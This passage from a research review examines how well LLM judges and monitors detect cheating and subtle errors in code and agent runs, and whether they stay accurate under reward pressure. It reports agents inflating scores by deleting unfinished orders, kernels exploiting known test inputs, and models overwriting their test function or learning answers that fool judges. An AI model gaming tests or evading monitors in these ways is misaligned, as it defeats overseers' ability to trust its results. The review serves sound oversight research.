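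The judges did best on cheating that leaves mechanical signs. Their F1 for naming the right kind of cheating was between 0.6 and 0.95 for changes to tests and similar tricks, but between 0 and 0.4 for kinds that depend on the wider context, such as using leaked information.

Deshpande and colleagues also read a sample of the judges' reasoning and found that the judges often excused poor code as an engineering deficiency, or treated a session as benign because the user had accepted the result. Calling a cheat a mistake counts as a miss on TRACE, but a judge of correctness could reject the code without deciding which it was.

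### What the cheats are compared with

An AUC for detecting cheating depends heavily on the *negatives*, the honest items that the cheats are compared with. The AUC is an average over pairs, so with two kinds of negatives it is a weighted average:

**AUC = share of correct solutions × AUC against them + share of honest failures × AUC against them**

Suppose a monitor separates cheats from correct solutions with an AUC of 0.95, but from honest failures with an AUC of only 0.60. Its overall AUC depends on how many of the negatives are correct solutions rather than honest failures. The same monitor would have an overall AUC of 0.915 if 90% of the negatives were correct solutions, 0.775 if half were, and 0.60 if none were.

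Kezendirane used the hardest negatives, which were honest failures whose scores were also higher than the agent's real progress. The agent had to check a list of orders against delivery records. Its visible score was the fraction of listed orders it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without checking them.

In one illustration, an honest agent processed all six orders but made errors in three, while a cheating agent processed three and removed the other three from the list. Both had a visible score of 100% and true progress of 50%. To label such cases, Kezendirane replayed each agent's actions, looked for known kinds of cheating, and calculated what the score would have been without the cheating.

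The table shows results for 14 episodes with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures. The AUC uses only the 29 honest failures with inflated scores.

| Monitor | Cheating episodes flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, main prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, alternative prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, main prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
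| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

The alternative prompt mostly made the 8-billion-parameter Llama monitor stricter. Gemini's estimated AUC was higher but imprecise (0.66 to 0.93). The fixed rules did best because they looked for exactly the two kinds of cheating that Kezendirane defined as positives.

Those rules didn't help detect an unfamiliar kind of cheating, in which the agent raised its score by adding orders that weren't part of the task and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the extra work correctly but didn't call it manipulation.

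The Llama monitor flagged all 25 cheating episodes when it had the full action log, and none of 25 honest episodes with the same number of unfinished orders. Yet all its explanations incorrectly described the agent as removing required orders. When the monitor also received a summary of what each action had changed, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest episodes too. All 25 cheating episodes followed a single script, so these results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar cheating.

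Kezendirane's monitors read action logs, not programs, so their AUCs don't estimate how well a judge would find bugs in code. The point about negatives still applies to code, though. In Zhang's test, the positives are honest failures and the negatives are genuine passes. If none of the false passes were cheats, as Zhang's search suggests, a monitor that flagged only cheating would have an AUC of 0.5 on this test. A judge that recognised every failure but ignored its cause would also have an AUC of 0.5 at separating cheats from honest failures.

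### Two judges on programs that had passed hidden tests

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges read programs that had already passed hidden tests stricter than the original ones. Language models had written these programs, called GPU kernels, to run calculations on graphics chips faster than PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The original tests used only positive inputs, so a kernel could gain speed by skipping the work that negative numbers require. The hidden tests reran each kernel with the inputs tripled, divided by 100 and made negative.

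Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then read the 453 kernels that passed these tests and still beat PyTorch. Each judge saw the reference program, the kernel's code and its measured speed and memory use. Both flagged the same 6 kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, Claude alone flagged another 8, and neither flagged the remaining 405.

The judges therefore gave the same verdict on 91% of the kernels, but they would have agreed on about 89% by chance because each one rarely flagged anything. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.18.

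A manual review concluded that four of the six kernels that both judges had flagged were cheating. The other two were written for the exact array sizes in the task, which is standard practice for fast kernels. Some of the four might be honest mistakes. One used a number's row instead of its column, and passed because the final result averaged about a billion random entries, which hid the error. The paper attributes this to the model exploiting its knowledge of the test inputs, but an ordinary indexing mistake would look the same.

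The question put to the judges also mixed cheating with incorrectness. They had to decide whether each kernel computed the same function as the reference, but the labels for kernels that didn't were "speed hack", "memory hack" or both. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 extra flags concerned special values and edge cases, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues call arguable correctness issues. Claude's 8 extra flags were for incorrect algebra that happened to give results close enough to pass.

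An audit of cheating can reasonably exclude those flags, which leaves 4 cheats (0.9% of the kernels). In an audit of correctness, a judge should find Claude's 8, which bring the total to 12 (2.6%). If all of GPT-5.5's extra flags were also justified, the total would be 46 (10.2%).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues then removed the test inputs from the prompts for the four problems and had models write the kernels again. The new kernels didn't contain the shortcuts. This is some evidence that the models had been exploiting what they knew about the inputs, but rewriting a kernel would often remove an accidental bug too. The paper describes no manual review of the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged, so the audit doesn't measure how many incorrect kernels both judges missed.

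## What a fixed test cannot show about reward pressure

A judge's AUC measures how well it ranks one stored set of programs, and Zhang's judges read only programs that already existed. A high AUC does not show that a judge could catch enough errors to keep weak tests from doing much harm in training, that it would stay accurate on the programs such training produces, or that it would stay accurate once its own verdict determined the reward. Zhang claims none of this for frontier models, and each claim needs its own experiment.

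### What training on weak tests did

Zhang measured the effect of weak tests without using a judge. Two sets of training runs used the same small Qwen model, the same 250 MBPP tasks, the same five random seeds and the same amount of computation, and ran for 400 steps. Zhang rewarded the model for passing the original tests in one set and for passing the extra tests in the other. The trained models then attempted 292 unseen tasks (128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection called HumanEval+) eight times each, and Zhang scored all the answers with the extra tests.

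The models trained on the extra tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of up to 1.5 points, twice that bound, as harmless. The models trained on the weak tests had collected 8.37 points more reward, so the extra reward was a poor guide to programming ability.

The bound is less reassuring because the models improved so little. Training raised pass rates by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

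An average can also hide a loss on particular tasks. Of the 128 unseen MBPP tasks, 47 had original tests known to accept wrong programs. On those 47, the models trained on weak tests were 1.60 points behind (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), and on the other 81 the difference was close to zero. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks account for 60% of the gap. When Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b, the models trained on weak tests were 1.39 points ahead on such tasks.

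False passes didn't become measurably more common during training. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. Their share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek-coder. This makes sense because false passes and genuine passes earn the same reward. Most of the errors also existed before training. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors that Zhang checked, the untrained models' false passes showed the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

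To test whether 400 steps was too short for false passes to grow, Zhang trained deepseek-coder and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds for each test suite. The share of groups in which every passing program was a false pass barely changed in either family, with a trend of about −0.01 points per 100 steps.

Only the deepseek-coder runs were precise enough for this to mean much. They had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. All the runs used the same 250 tasks, and none of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

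These runs give some evidence that a judge stays accurate on the incorrect programs that training with weak tests produces. The false passes in Zhang's first judge experiment had earned reward during this training, and the judges distinguished them well from correct programs. Zhang doesn't report separate AUCs for early and late steps, but the programs' errors changed so little during training that a large drop in AUC seems unlikely for these small models. Larger models or longer training could produce different errors.

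If a judge were added to the reward, false passes would no longer all earn the same amount. Those the judge accepts would earn more than those it rejects, so training would favour the errors the judge misses.

### How AUC can fall while the judge stays the same

Suppose that 90% of a model's wrong programs contain an obvious kind of bug, and the judge accepts 5% of these. The other 10% contain a subtle kind, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Overall, it accepts

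**0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%**

of the wrong programs. Now keep only the accepted programs, and suppose that the model's next programs have the same mix. Out of every 1,000 wrong programs, 45 with obvious bugs and 90 with subtle bugs got through, so two thirds of the wrong programs now have subtle bugs. The judge accepts

**1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 90% ≈ 62%**

of them. It would still give every program the same verdict as before, but it now sees different programs. A second round of selection raises its false acceptance to about 88%.

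The effect on the AUC and on the programs depends on how often the judge accepts correct programs. In the table, half of all programs are correct at the start, and the judge's yes or no is treated as a binary score.

| Rounds of selection | Wrong programs accepted | AUC if the judge accepts 95% of correct programs | Share of programs correct | AUC if it accepts 80% | Share of programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
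| 0 | 13.5% | 0.91 | 50% | 0.83 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.67 | 88% | 0.59 | 86% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.54 | 92% | 0.46 | 88% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.53 | 97% | 0.45 | 49% |

With the judge that accepts 95% of correct programs, the AUC drops almost to chance while the programs keep getting better. Selection has removed nearly all the errors the judge can detect, so most of the remaining errors are ones it cannot. A falling AUC therefore does not prove harm, and may even indicate that the judge has worked as intended.

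The stricter judge accepts 90% of programs with subtle bugs and 80% of correct ones. The programs still improve at first because the obvious bugs disappear. After the second round they get steadily worse, and by round 20 slightly more than half are wrong. The initial AUC of 0.83 does not indicate that this will happen, because subtle bugs affect only 5% of programs at the start.

Real training shifts a model's tendencies more gradually than this. The model can also produce new errors that weren't in the original mix, which a test on stored programs can't include.

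### When errors should fade

*Rate or Fate?* gives a theory of when training overcomes a checker's mistakes. It depends on Youden's J, which here is the share of correct programs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. These two shares are also the average rewards of a correct program and a wrong one. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, leaves the difference between them at J, and the standard version then divides it by the spread of the rewards:

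**average advantage of correct programs − average advantage of wrong ones = J ÷ spread of rewards**

Dividing by the spread doesn't change the sign. If J is positive, wrong programs become rarer until they disappear, and the checker's errors only slow this down. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If J is negative, wrong programs become more common until they replace the correct ones. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes writes a correct program, since otherwise there is no correct program to reinforce.

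Zhang's weak tests accept some wrong programs but still separate right programs from wrong ones on average, so the theory predicts that false passes will decline. They declined slightly in the deepseek-coder runs but persisted in the other two model families. The runs may have been too short or too imprecise to show a slow decline.

The theory's prediction depends on the current value of J, and *Rate or Fate?* notes that both acceptance rates may drift during training. In the example above, the stricter judge's J starts at 0.67, drops to 0.18 after one round and is slightly negative after two, when the programs start to get worse. The example agrees with the theory if J is recalculated after every round. Measuring J once on stored programs and assuming it stays positive would give the wrong prediction.

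J also needs to be positive on each task, because GRPO compares programs only with others written for the same task. A judge with a J of 0.8 on nine tasks and −0.6 on a tenth averages 0.66, but training would still promote wrong code on the tenth. Even a large test suite can have this problem. On Mbpp/806, a bug in the reference solution makes the extra tests reject every fully correct program.

The effect of training also depends on whether the judge accepts some wrong answers to a task more often than others. The main equations in *Rate or Fate?* give every wrong answer to a task the same chance of acceptance. Under that assumption, training spreads the remaining wrong answers evenly across the different kinds. If a judge accepts one kind much more often than the others, we should expect training to concentrate the wrong answers in that kind.

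*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied checkers that consistently give the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, levelled off early or collapsed. According to Zhang, these were arithmetic experiments with deliberately added errors, and the pattern of the errors mattered more than their overall rate. The experiments show that systematic errors can ruin training, but they don't measure how often real judges make such errors.

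### When a model trains on a judge's verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 unseen problems, the model accepted 94% of its answers after training, up from 72% before, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

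Since the model was both writer and judge, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having a frozen copy of the original model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 44% to 93%. These figures come from only 128 problems, but the increases are far too large to be sampling noise. Because the judge was frozen, the increases came from changes in the wrong answers, as in the worked example.

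Models that weren't used in the training also accepted the new errors more often. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the wrong answers produced before training and 77% of those produced after, and its J fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Zhou then rewarded only answers that three models from different developers all accepted, but the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that rewarding the judge's verdict, rather than the training method, caused the inflated scores.

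The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. When the models could reason, 76% to 88% of their answers were correct before training, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points afterward. The gap was smaller partly because acceptance can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

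Zhou's experiment on code involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged each program by reading it. Zhou compared a single program per problem with the program the judge preferred out of 16. Choosing the preferred program widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

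Part of that growth is expected, because with 16 attempts most problems have at least one program that the judge accepts, even if none is correct. The 2-point gain is more informative. A good judge should have picked out more correct programs, unless the model's attempts at any given problem were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. An 8-billion-parameter judge did better on the same programs, but its gap still reached 38 points.

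### Judges that solve the task first

Zhou also found a way to make a judge accept far fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of them when told to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 72%, so it can't have been working independently when it recomputed an answer it had already seen.

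This method also remained reliable when used as a training reward. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, and rewarded the model only when the two answers matched. Across three runs, the method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

Code is harder because two correct programs can look completely different, so the exact-match guarantee no longer applies. The judge has to decide whether its own solution and the submitted program would behave alike. On Zhou's programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap fell from 38 to 23 points when it solved each problem first. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

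Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence on the judge's ability with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which read the code. Gozel counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test suite. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs were wrongly approved.

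| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that solves the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did and praised it. When the judge had to solve the task first, its own solution was correct, and it no longer approved wrong programs. In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. One of those runs ended with programs that passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

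Gozel also had each judge solve every task three times. Opus solved the interval task once and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as the ordinary judge it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs. Gozel recommends checking whether a judge can solve the tasks before using one that solves the task first, since the check costs only pennies.

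The check also suggests that the perfect result on intervals was partly luck. A judge that solves a task one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong solution, and the search might then have ended as it did on the duration task.

These results rest on two tasks with two runs each. Sonnet solved the study's other two tasks from the first round, so the search had no errors to exploit. On the interval task, wrongly approved programs appeared in the first round and remained common, so selection mostly preserved an error Sonnet was already making. This is weaker evidence than Zhou's training runs that selection can find new errors that the judge misses.

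### Imperfect checkers that still helped

A checker can make many mistakes and still improve a model. *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy on unseen tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the theory predicts. Zhang's models also improved when trained on the weak tests. The artificial errors are an easy case, however, because they are random, so a model can't learn to write programs that trigger them.

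Zeng and colleagues successfully trained a model on a judge's scores, which is closer to the case in question. But their judge had a reference fix to compare against, which probably made it harder to fool.

A benchmark of training interventions tested judges on detecting cheating rather than incorrect code. Qwen3-4B was trained on LeetCode problems in a setup where a program could overwrite the function that tested it. Without any countermeasure, the trained model did this to pass off wrong solutions in about 79% of its answers. The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read the programs during training and flag any that cheated.

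Haiku's accuracy as a judge was 67% on a stored set of programs but only about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats, and taking reward away from flagged programs gave real protection against cheating. Leaving flagged programs out of the training updates was less effective, and the model being trained learned to cheat in two of three runs. Both methods also made that model worse at coding, probably because Haiku flagged so many honest programs.

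In this benchmark, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy on average between the start and end of runs where the model learned to cheat. In one run with the Haiku judge, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs with cheating to tell whether training had taught the model to evade its monitors. But the drop from 67% to 50% shows that a judge's score on stored programs can poorly predict its accuracy during training, even when the judge remains useful.

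These results are compatible with Zhou's. A penalty can work with an inaccurate judge if cheating is easy to recognise and most attempts to cheat lose their reward. Zhou's models had a harder task that they usually failed, and the judge often accepted their wrong answers from the start. A judge checking a strong model's code may face a mix of the two situations, in which few programs are wrong but most of the wrong ones have subtle errors.

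### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether a judge of code stays accurate under reward pressure, an experiment has to measure it repeatedly while a model trains. It could work like this:

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt, settings and cut-off before training starts, and don't change them.
2. Train two sets of models from the same starting point, with several seeds each. One set earns its reward by passing a weak test suite, and the other must also satisfy the judge.
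3. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 100 steps or so. Have each checkpoint write new programs for the same tasks, including some that are not used in training, and keep the programs that pass the reward tests.
4. Run the extra tests, then have people audit the programs that fail and a sample of those that pass. The auditors shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a program or how the judge scored it.
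5. Have the judge score programs from all the checkpoints in random order.
6. For each checkpoint, report the pooled and within-task AUCs, the detection and false-alarm rates at the original cut-off, and the share of programs that are really correct.

If the AUC falls by the same amount in both sets, the programs have become harder to judge, but probably not because the judge's verdict was rewarded. A larger fall for the models that had to satisfy the judge would point to reward pressure. Drawing the same tasks for both sets in each bootstrap resample would make this comparison more precise, but the analysis also has to allow for differences between seeds.

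The rates at the original cut-off can change even if the AUC doesn't. Suppose that by the end of training, the judge's probability that a program is correct is 20 percentage points higher for every program. The ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but fewer wrong programs fall below the cut-off. The AUC can also drop while the programs improve, as in the selection example, so a report of the AUC has to include the share of correct programs.

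If training succeeds in removing most of the false passes, the later checkpoints will have too few left to estimate their AUCs precisely. The researchers would then need to collect more programs from those checkpoints, ideally from more tasks.

A second judge with no role in the reward should score the same programs. If AUC falls only for the judge used in the reward, the model has probably learned weaknesses specific to that judge, and a different judge could replace it. If both AUCs fall, as happened with Zhou's mathematics answers, replacing the judge is less likely to help.

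The software around the judge needs checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that repeatedly rewrote a code-quality judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite deleted the scoring guide. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. An experiment on reward pressure should therefore count replies without a readable rating separately and never give them a default reward.

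Zhou's test with a frozen judge comes closest to this design, but it used mathematics problems with known answers, so it needed no audit. For code, part of the work could start with existing models, because Zhang kept the final versions of the trained deepseek-coder and Llama models. Comparing a judge's AUC on their programs with its AUC on the untrained models' programs would show whether training on weak tests alone makes errors harder to spot. Testing a judge whose own verdict determines the reward would still require new training runs.
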